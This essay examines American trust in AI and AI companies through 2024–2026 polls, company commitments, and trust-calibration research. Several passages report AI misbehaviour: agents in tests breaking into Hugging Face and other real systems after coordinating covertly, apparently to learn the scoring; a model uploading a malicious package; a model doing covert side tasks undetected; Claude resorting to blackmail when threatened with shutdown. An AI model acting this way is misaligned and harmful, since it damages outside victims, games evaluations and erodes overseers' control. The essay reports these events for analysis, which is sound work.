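In the United States, use of AI has recently grown while trust in it has fallen. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands rose from about 6 points at the start of 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. When Morning Consult asked about AI in general, the share who did not trust it at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

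AI is the tenth most distrusted of the 198 product categories that Morning Consult tracks. On average, 25.5% of the people who know an AI brand distrust it. Tobacco comes first, at 32.2%, and social media is just behind AI at 25.4%. These opinions may not be firm, since on average 58% of Americans have no view on a given AI brand.

In an earlier survey by Rutgers University's National AI Opinion Monitor, which Schumann reported in February 2025, 47% of nearly 4,800 Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 39% for social media and 42% for Congress. Rutgers asked about the technology and Morning Consult asked about brands, so the two results fit the view that people separate a tool from its maker, but they don't prove it because the surveys were 18 months apart. The Rutgers survey also found no such separation for companies that use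 AI. Search Engine Journal's *Public Trust In AI Surpasses Social Media, Rutgers Study Finds* reports that 50% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, about the same share as trusted AI itself.

Rutgers University repeated its survey in July 2026 with 5,154 people. According to its report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share who had used a major AI tool had risen from 50% to 72%, but confidence in AI had barely changed, at 46%. The rise in use means that tens of millions of Americans had tried AI for the first time. The confidence figure needn't conflict with the decline Morning Consult found, since confidence could have risen during 2025 and then fallen back, as trust in the brands did.

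### Why people use things they distrust

Using a product reveals very little about whether someone trusts it, though a company might argue that people's actions show what they really believe and that nearly three quarters of Americans have now used its industry's products. Suppose a chatbot would save someone an amount *B* of time or money compared with their next best option, that they think it will fail them with probability *q*, and that a failure would set them back by *L*. It makes sense to use the chatbot whenever *B* is greater than *qL*. Someone with a very low opinion of the chatbot can still meet that condition if the benefit is large or a failure would do little harm. For example, a programmer who can run the code and see whether it works has little to lose from a bad answer.

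Some people have no good alternative, which makes *B* large however bad the tool is. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Frequent use doesn't seem to reassure people, since 48% of daily users said they were worried about the technology. Enock and Margetts also found mixed feelings in Britain, where 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks.

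The term *L* also includes only what the user stands to lose. If a model helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, someone who used the same model to plan a holiday loses nothing. In the extreme case of catastrophic risk, someone could believe that an AI company has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster and still sensibly ask its chatbot for a recipe, because giving up the recipe would not make the disaster less likely. So their subscription doesn't show whether they believe the company's assurances about catastrophic risk.

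The evidence that use and trust go together is better for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of people who use AI chatbots trusted the news they provide, against 17% of those who don't. Good experiences may have led users to trust chatbots, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to use them. The Reuters Institute leans towards the second explanation, since using a chatbot for news is still a deliberate choice. It found a weaker link between trust and use for social media, where people come across news while doing something else. The link may also weaken for AI as companies build it into search engines and office software that people already use. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI or when it is being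 used, and people can hardly learn from using AI if they don't know they are using it.

### What users can and can't find out for themselves

The idea that people judge AI by using it is most convincing for claims about accuracy on familiar tasks. An accountant can tell whether a chatbot has understood a tax rule she works with every week, and if it keeps getting the rule wrong, no press release will persuade her otherwise. Experience is less help on unfamiliar subjects. Between 63% and 70% of Enock and Margetts's respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat to be accurate about subjects such as health, legal matters and elections, where many of them would struggle to spot an error. In a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), 42.4% of users said they were sometimes uncertain because they couldn't tell whether an answer was accurate. (F-Secure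 sells security software, so it has an interest in the result.)

Ordinary use provides almost no evidence for some safety claims, such as claims about rare failures. Suppose a tool is either sound and never fails, or has a fault that ruins one task in 20. A faulty tool would get through 50 tasks without a mistake only 8% of the time, so 50 successes in a row raise the odds that the tool is sound by a factor of about 13. If the fault instead shows up in one conversation in a million, 1,000 good conversations raise those odds by only 0.1%. If a million people each had 1,000 conversations with the faulty system, it would fail about 1,000 times, and at least 99.9% of them would never see a failure. The company could notice the pattern if it kept everyone's conversations and searched them.

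Resistance to misuse is hard to observe because most users never try to misuse a chatbot. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes HumaneBench, a test whose researchers found that most chatbots behave safely by default but are easy to steer into manipulative or harmful responses. OpenAI's results on how often Astra refuses forbidden hacking help concern people trying to trick the model. A well-meaning user sees only Astra's default behavior, so a year of pleasant conversations is not evidence for or against those results.

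Users have even less evidence about a model when a company runs it internally, for example to write its own code or help with its research. They can't see what the model does there, and its behavior with customers may be a poor guide, especially if it can carry out covert side tasks without detection, as Anthropic reported of Mythos 5.1. The comparison with cars also fails because a car stays roughly the same after its owner buys it, while companies keep adjusting and retraining chatbots in ways that users rarely see, as the researchers told Project Liberty. A user who had a good experience with a chatbot last year may therefore have been using a different model.

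A good experience with a model can even make a user more worried about it. A programmer who finds that a model is very good at spotting security flaws in her own code has learned that it could probably spot them in other people's code as well. That should make her like the product more and also worry more about who else has it.

Americans do seem to hold separate opinions about usefulness and safety. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a poll of more than 10,000 people, half did not trust AI to be helpful, but two thirds did not trust it to be safe. The Rutgers question about acting in the public interest also concerns something that no one can check by using a chatbot. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Using the same few chatbots is unlikely to have moved the two groups in opposite directions.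 More likely, both were reacting to what they heard about AI and the people in charge of it.

In the formula for updating on a company's assurance, *p* is the listener's belief before the company speaks. Experience with a product can change *p* for claims about everyday accuracy, so the company's assurance adds little. Experience barely changes *p* for claims about misuse, internal deployment and rare catastrophes, so the listener has to rely on the company's credibility or on someone else's checks. Such claims make up most of a system card, and low trust in companies most damages the credibility of these claims, however much people like the product.

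Customers may give a company little reason to repair that damage, since they can keep paying for a useful chatbot without believing what its maker says about catastrophic risk. Pressure is more likely to come from regulators, insurers and voters, many of whom need to know about harm to people who never chose to use the system. People can also trust a tool more than its maker and still blame the maker when the tool does harm. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that most participants in a Global Dialogues round on AI systems that act on a user's behalf placed the main responsibility for harm on the builders, not on users or regulators.

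## The view that AI companies have earned their own distrust

By 2026, ChatGPT had been on the market for more than three years, and people could judge the honesty of AI companies by those companies' own record of promises kept and missed, rather than by Facebook's record. Low trust in AI companies may be mostly a response to what they have done and said.

The claim that AI companies have earned the public's distrust can mean that their conduct *caused* it, which depends on what people noticed and when. It can also mean that their conduct *justifies* distrust, so that someone who knew the whole record would set *b*, the chance that a company would call an unsafe system safe, fairly high. Polls can help test only the causal claim, because a company can deserve distrust for a broken promise that hardly anyone heard about.

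People who blame the companies also disagree about what the companies did wrong. Some say the companies' reassurances failed. Others, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, say the companies frightened people by exaggerating the danger.

### How little people trust the companies

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on September 30, found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

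Of the same respondents, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In their daily lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), and 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

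For safety claims, the most relevant result may be that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, with 9% opposed. This suggests that few people consider a company's own word sufficient. It doesn't prove that they think the companies are lying, since most people also want inspectors in restaurants they like.

Distrust of the companies is also political. According to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), people dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence over lawmakers. Someone who objects to lobbying may still believe a system card, so some of the 74% may not be rejecting safety claims.

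### What the timing suggests

Old scandals alone would not explain the recent rise in distrust, because distrust left over from them should have stayed level or slowly faded. Each year, Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust rose gradually for two years, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39%.

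Inherited distrust can't explain that reversal by itself, because nothing about Cambridge Analytica changed between 2025 and 2026. This explanation also fits the age pattern poorly. The youngest adults were about ten when the Cambridge Analytica story broke, yet among adults under 30, trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

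Something new lowered trust, but it may not have been misconduct by AI companies. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets. Over the same period, Gallup reports, the share of Americans who see businesses in general as a positive force in people's lives fell from 65% to 61%, matching the four-point fall in trust. Meanwhile, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79% overall, and from 62% to 75% among adults under 30, the group whose trust fell furthest.

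Pew's figures suggest that jobs are also a source of concern about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Among adults under 30, however, it has risen from 39% to 55% since 2024, while the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has risen from 61% to 73%. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, the concerned share has fallen from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Nearly all of the overall rise since 2021 came in a single year, when most Americans had seen very little of AI. This weakens the interpretation in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) that the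 rise shows people trust AI less the more they see of it.

In February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and found that about six in ten were not confident in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the exact figure as 59%, the same as in 2024. This counts against the idea that the companies' conduct over those two years made people trust them less.

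The total stayed level, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Doubt about the companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, although both groups were judging the same companies. Doubt about the government's ability to regulate AI also fell among Republicans, from 70% to 61%, and rose among Democrats, from 54% to 74%. The change of president in January 2025 is the obvious explanation for the government figures, and it may also explain much of the change in doubt about the companies.

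Beginning in July 2026, several companies' models broke into outside systems during testing. If failures of that kind cause distrust, opinion should have worsened afterwards. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which can be compared with Pew's February survey. Quinnipiac University also asked about harm in two polls of the same name, one in March and one in September.

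| Opinion | Source | Before 2026 | 2026, before the incidents | 2026, after the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (May) | – |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI is developing too fast | Gottfried and colleagues; Fortune | – | 63% (February) | 64% (October) |
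| Little or no confidence in companies on AI | Pew Research Center | 59% (2024) | 59% (February) | – |

Public opinion soured mostly before the incidents, and there is little sign that it soured further afterward. The comparison is rough because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer on the pace of AI and the October poll apparently did not. A break-in at a software company also may not change what people expect from AI in their daily lives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of September 18–21, describes a different trend. The best evidence would be a question about trust in AI companies' leaders, asked in June and again in September. Quinnipiac's 74% was measured only once, so it can't show whether opinion changed over the summer.

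Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) found that opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% in February–March to 61% in June–July. Mostly the same people answered both surveys. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within sampling error. Building data centers is company conduct in a broad sense, but it has little to do with whether a model is safe.

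The timing is good evidence that inherited distrust is not the only cause, but fairly weak evidence that broken safety promises replaced it. Concerns about jobs and data centers fit the dates better. Many people may also be reacting to the companies more from emotion than from judgment. Rutgers University found that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026, while their confidence in it barely changed.

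### Promises the companies missed or weakened

A listener who wants to estimate *b* can look at how AI companies have treated their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, is the broadest attempt to score them. It uses a detailed rubric, based on the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onward, to score 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

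The rubric counts only public evidence, and a company has some reason not to publish the details of its security, so a company that scores zero may still protect its weights. The low scores do show that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word. For them, that is nearly as bad as a broken promise, because a company that kept its word without publishing evidence looks the same as one that did nothing.

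In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give a new team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was to work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and one, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had more to do.

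Google had promised to publish reports on its significant new models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without one, then published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it publishes a card when a model becomes generally available. That policy is coherent, but people were already using the model, and a report on its risks would have been most useful to them before they started.

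Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic openly weakened that promise by adopting a new policy that no longer binds it to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

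Each of these explanations is reasonable on its own. Kaplan's may even be right, since a pause by one company could leave the field to less careful ones. But it also means that the 2023 promise depended on what competitors did, and people who relied on the promise then would have wanted to know that. They could fairly conclude that any of these companies will keep similar promises only until keeping them hurts the business. This judgment about integrity applies much more to promises about future conduct than to reports of test results.

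Probably few people drew this conclusion, though. More than half of Americans have no opinion of a typical AI brand, according to the Morning Consult figures, so a model card published three weeks late is unlikely to have affected national polls. These cases are better evidence that distrust is justified than that the companies' missed promises caused it.

### When models under test attacked real targets

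The incidents of summer 2026 got much more attention. They were also more awkward for the companies, because they happened during the testing that companies cite when they call a model safe. In these tests, a developer lets a model try to hack into systems in a closed environment to learn what it can do before customers get it. The public has to trust that the environment is closed.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An August report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

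Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. British government testers reported a separate incident. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

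A listener's estimate of *b* depends on how often testing reveals a danger (*d*) and how often the company then admits it (*h*). The incidents should lower a listener's opinion of the companies' ability, because several companies failed to contain their own tests. The effect on the estimate of *d* is less clear, because the tests did expose dangerous behavior, but partly by accident and in ways that harmed other people. The disclosures are weak evidence that *h* is high. They would be stronger evidence if the companies could have kept quiet, but the owner of a hacked system may well notice and complain.

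The Hugging Face story does persuade people when they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which a case for safety guardrails worked with conservative and liberal men and women. The case began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to the Hugging Face break-in, and finally to future catastrophe. Focus groups can't show how many people had heard of the incident or changed their minds because of it, but they suggest that a real event makes a distant risk easier to take seriously.

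### The charge that the companies exaggerated the danger

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks warnings about AI's dangers caused the public's distrust of it. In an open letter, *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he cites a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it. In China, the figures were 10% and 54%. He argues that leading companies have hyped the danger to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for example by comparing it to nuclear weapons. He also suggests that some people stoke fear to get laws passed that hold back competing products, such as open-source models.

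Ng's example is an Anthropic study in which Claude, threatened with being shut down, resorted to blackmail. He writes that skilled researchers had worked hard to create a situation in which the model would do this, but news reports led many people to think it had happened naturally. Here he mostly faults journalism, though he thinks the story will hurt AI for a long time.

The timing gives Ng some support. The big jump in Pew's measure of concern came between 2022 and 2023, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. However, ChatGPT also came out during that period, and seeing what it could do could have been enough to worry people. Trust in businesses' use of AI then improved for two years, which is hard to explain if the warnings did lasting harm.

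Ng regrets that "a significant fraction of the public has taken this seriously". If so, the warnings made people think worse of AI because people believed them, which is not evidence that people disbelieve AI companies. Ng may therefore have identified a cause of fear without explaining why people doubt the companies' assurances.

The usual reply to Ng is that the people issuing the warnings are sincere and that many of them have nothing to sell. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed the 2023 statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. It also cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Among the 1,321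 who answered that question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Those figures support both sides. A 5% chance of extinction is an enormous risk by any normal standard, so the companies didn't invent the concern. But some of the best-known people warning about AI put the risk well above the typical researcher's estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10% to 20% from Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Sincere people can still overestimate a risk, and those who think it is high may be especially likely to join a company founded to deal with it.

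Axios also reports a case that tests the marketing theory. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he and others there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Many people saw this as either a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion.

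The marketing explanation fits the first part of his statement better than the second. A warning can also serve as advertising, but a company has much less reason to tell investors and regulators that it doesn't know how to control what it is building, so that admission is more likely to be sincere.

The summer's incidents also weaken part of Ng's argument. He objected that researchers had engineered the blackmail, but nobody designed the OpenAI test to make agents attack Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they were already primed to hack, and breaking into a website is far less serious than human extinction. But the attack shows that alarming behavior can appear even when researchers aren't trying to elicit it.

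### Do people believe the warnings?

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 American adults in September. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, and 48% wanted a pause in development.

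Landymore goes a little too far in concluding that the public largely believes what AI leaders say. People who don't call the warnings a stunt may still be unsure about them, and people who fear AI may not have got that fear from AI leaders. Ron Theusch, for example, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for the story in Fortune, brought up *The Terminator*.

Some people also hold this belief rather weakly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but nearly all of them left AI off their list of the two most important issues. They may feel that voting won't help, or "likely" may be an easy answer to give a pollster about something that seems far away.

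Kestin and Soares tried to measure whether an argument changes people's minds. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then discussed the subject with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after.

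The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents had to choose among seven ranges, so the median moved only from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. Those who had heard little about the subject changed most, with nine of 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

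This audience was very unlike the public. People who spend an evening on a talk about human extinction are probably already interested in the subject, and half of this audience put the risk at around 50% or more before the talk began. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The speaker and the moderator ran the survey themselves. Most importantly for credibility, Soares doesn't work for an AI company and wants the companies to stop, so his success is weak evidence of how people would respond to the same warning from someone who plans to keep building.

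Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) provides some interview evidence on this view. It recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults in March and April. Respondents were given Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether they trusted him to manage the risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the danger, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. Musk is an unusual case, because people have strong opinions about him for many other reasons.

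### Whether the warning and the assurance conflict

Those respondents had noticed a problem that affects the whole industry. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when a company says AI may become vastly more powerful, the obvious response is to ask why the company is racing to build it. Critics see such warnings as either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing.

The two statements often don't contradict each other, because they are about different things. OpenAI's post on Astra warned about what the model could do and then said that its safeguards were good enough, just as a chemical company can say that chlorine is deadly and that its tanks are sound. A company can also consistently say that today's model is safe enough to release and that a much stronger one might not be.

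A company that thinks AI might end in catastrophe but keeps building it is harder to judge. Its defense is that others will build the technology anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a careful company stays out and 10% if it takes part, because it develops better safety methods that others copy. Taking part is then the safer choice, even though a 10% chance of catastrophe is appalling. But if the company's presence also makes its rivals hurry, and this adds three percentage points, the chance becomes 13%, and the company is increasing the danger despite sincerely believing that it helps.

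The defense is logically sound, but it assumes that rivals would go ahead regardless, that this company is more careful than they are, and that it doesn't speed them up much. These are large claims that outsiders can't easily check, and the company has an obvious interest in believing them. A company that says its technology could be catastrophic, and that it should therefore be allowed to build it, is asking for much more trust than one that says only that its product works.

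The warning also makes the assurance harder to believe. In the earlier example, an assurance raised a listener's confidence from 70% to 88%. If the company's own warnings had first lowered that confidence to 50%, the same assurance would raise it only to 76%. Reaching 88% would require a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 instead of 3.2.

The two statements do conflict when the company admits that it doesn't know how to do what it asks people to trust it with. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, nobody yet has grounds to trust Anthropic to build one safely. The company could still, without contradicting itself, ask people to trust it to find a plan first, or to stop if it can't. The second request is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

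According to Landymore, Amodei called in September for the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. This partly answers the charge of inconsistency, because a company can call for a joint slowdown and keep racing in the meantime if it really believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing. But the call is also easy to make while no agreement exists. A company that meant it would presumably be willing to state in advance what its rivals would have to do before it slowed down, and how anyone would confirm that they had done it.

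## Is low trust a mistake? What research on trust calibration predicts

Some of the 74% of Americans with little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies may still be angry at Facebook, and others may be reacting to what the AI companies have done. Neither explanation shows whether 74% is too many, because that depends on how much trust the companies deserve.

Psychologists and engineers have made this kind of comparison for decades, mostly for machines. Their research on trust calibration explains much about how people come to trust a system too much or too little, but only part of it applies to what the public believes about companies.

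### Trusting a machine too much or too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three mistakes people make with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it so heavily that nobody catches its failures. *Disuse* is neglecting it when it would have helped. *Abuse* is a mistake by managers and designers, who automate a job without enough thought for how this affects the people still working alongside the machine.

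*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, however, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

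Disuse can start for good reason. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and these often happen because designers don't account for how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of dangerous faults and goes off in only 1% of checks where there is no fault. If one check in 1,000 involves a dangerous fault, about ten in eleven alarms will be false. An operator who starts ignoring the alarm is right that most alarms are false, but will still miss the real fault. The public could likewise start ignoring warnings about AI if many of them pass without visible harm.

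Lee and See distinguish calibration from two other qualities of trust, resolution and specificity. *Calibration* is the match between trust and capability. Someone who expects a transcription tool to get 95% of words right is well calibrated if it does. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust separates better systems from worse ones. Someone who expects about 80% accuracy from each of three tools that are right 60%, 80% and 100% of the time has poor resolution. Her expectations are right on average, but she trusts the worst tool too much and the best too little. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A lawyer who lets a chatbot tidy her prose but looks up every case it cites has high functional specificity. If she also goes back to checking its edits whenever the company replaces the model, she has high temporal specificity.

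Polls about AI companies can measure little of the resolution or specificity of people's trust, because a respondent has to give a single answer about many companies that also covers their skill at testing, their honesty about the results and their promises for the future.

People may generalize from one machine's failure to others mainly when they have no other information. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. In Longoni and colleagues' study, however, one state's faulty algorithm made participants expect errors from another state's. The operators could watch each controller at work, while Longoni's participants had only a news story about one of the two algorithms.

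### Where earlier distrust comes in

*Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a later review of 127 studies, divides the influences on trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Situational trust* depends on circumstances, such as the weather and the light for a self-driving car, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. *Learned trust* comes from what a person knows about the specific system. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, people have initial learned trust before they use the system and develop dynamic learned trust as they use it.

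Anger about Cambridge Analytica could affect two of these layers. According to *More Than a Feeling*, dispositional trust rests partly on early experiences of trusting, so people who grew up with platform scandals may be slower to trust any new technology. The anger could also lower initial learned trust. According to *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, which concerns self-driving cars, trust before first use depends on disposition and on second-hand information, and people have already heard a lot about Google and Meta.

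Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) point out in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* that people may also see a machine as an extension of its designers, in which case what they think the designers intended also affects their trust in it. However, they add that people usually assume a machine exists to do them good, even when its developers built it for selfish reasons. That might help explain why people in the Global Dialogues surveys trusted chatbots so much more than the companies behind them.

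Experience can change these first impressions. Lee and See report that a person's general disposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship progresses. *Remotely seeing is believing* reports that even this disposition can shift over the long term. But in the studies that Lee and See review, people trusted a system less if it had been unreliable at first, even after it improved.

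Distrust can also prevent the experience that would correct it. People tend not to use a system they distrust, so they learn little more about it. The problem is worst with automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because an operator who has switched to manual control can't see how well the controller would have performed.

Most Americans have used a chatbot, but that experience tells them little about whether a company's claims about misuse or catastrophe are true. A person's general tendency to trust and the company's reputation normally matter less as the person gains experience, but they may therefore continue to matter just as much for these claims.

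### How to tell whether reliance is appropriate

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated reveals little about whether it is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Those who trusted their chosen system more were more likely to believe that their trust matched its performance, but overconfident users would believe that too. Rehman acknowledges that measuring actual calibration requires independent evidence of the system's performance, which the survey did not collect.

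People's stated trust also only roughly predicts their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they would rely on an AI system explained only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

Researchers therefore prefer to watch people make decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies. In 20 of them, participants answered a question, saw an AI's advice, and then answered again. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this set-up in 2023:

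- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps their own answer.

Neither measure counts cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

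Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with an AI on 40 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 20 and wrong on the other 20. Ana and Ben each switch to its answer 20 times.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (out of 20) | 18 | 10 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (out of 20) | 2 | 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Correct final answers (out of 40) | 36 | 20 |

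Ana and Ben rely on the AI equally often, but only Ana relies on it appropriately. Ben would do as well by tossing a coin, and trusting the AI more wouldn't help him. If he switched 30 times, still without telling good advice from bad, he would gain five correct answers and lose five.

More trust would help Ben if the AI were usually right. If it were right on 30 of the 40 questions, he could get 30 correct by always accepting its advice, but his relative self-reliance would be zero. So someone's accuracy can improve without them getting better at judging advice.

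Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used an older one, which looks only at whether people end up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The other two looked at how far the technology sways people, for better or worse. Participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so the results may not hold for experts.

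### What helps people tell good advice from bad

The obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. They were advised by an AI that used both photographs and specifications and was right 75% of the time. Participants relied on the advice appropriately in 61.8% of cases when they saw it alone, and in 63.9% when it came with a written explanation. Adding the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications raised this to 66.9%.

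These gains came from agreeing with the AI more often, not from spotting its mistakes. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. They also followed the advice more when they saw the two separate verdicts match, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that a match did not indicate accuracy. Someone who accepted all the advice would have relied on the AI appropriately in 75% of cases.

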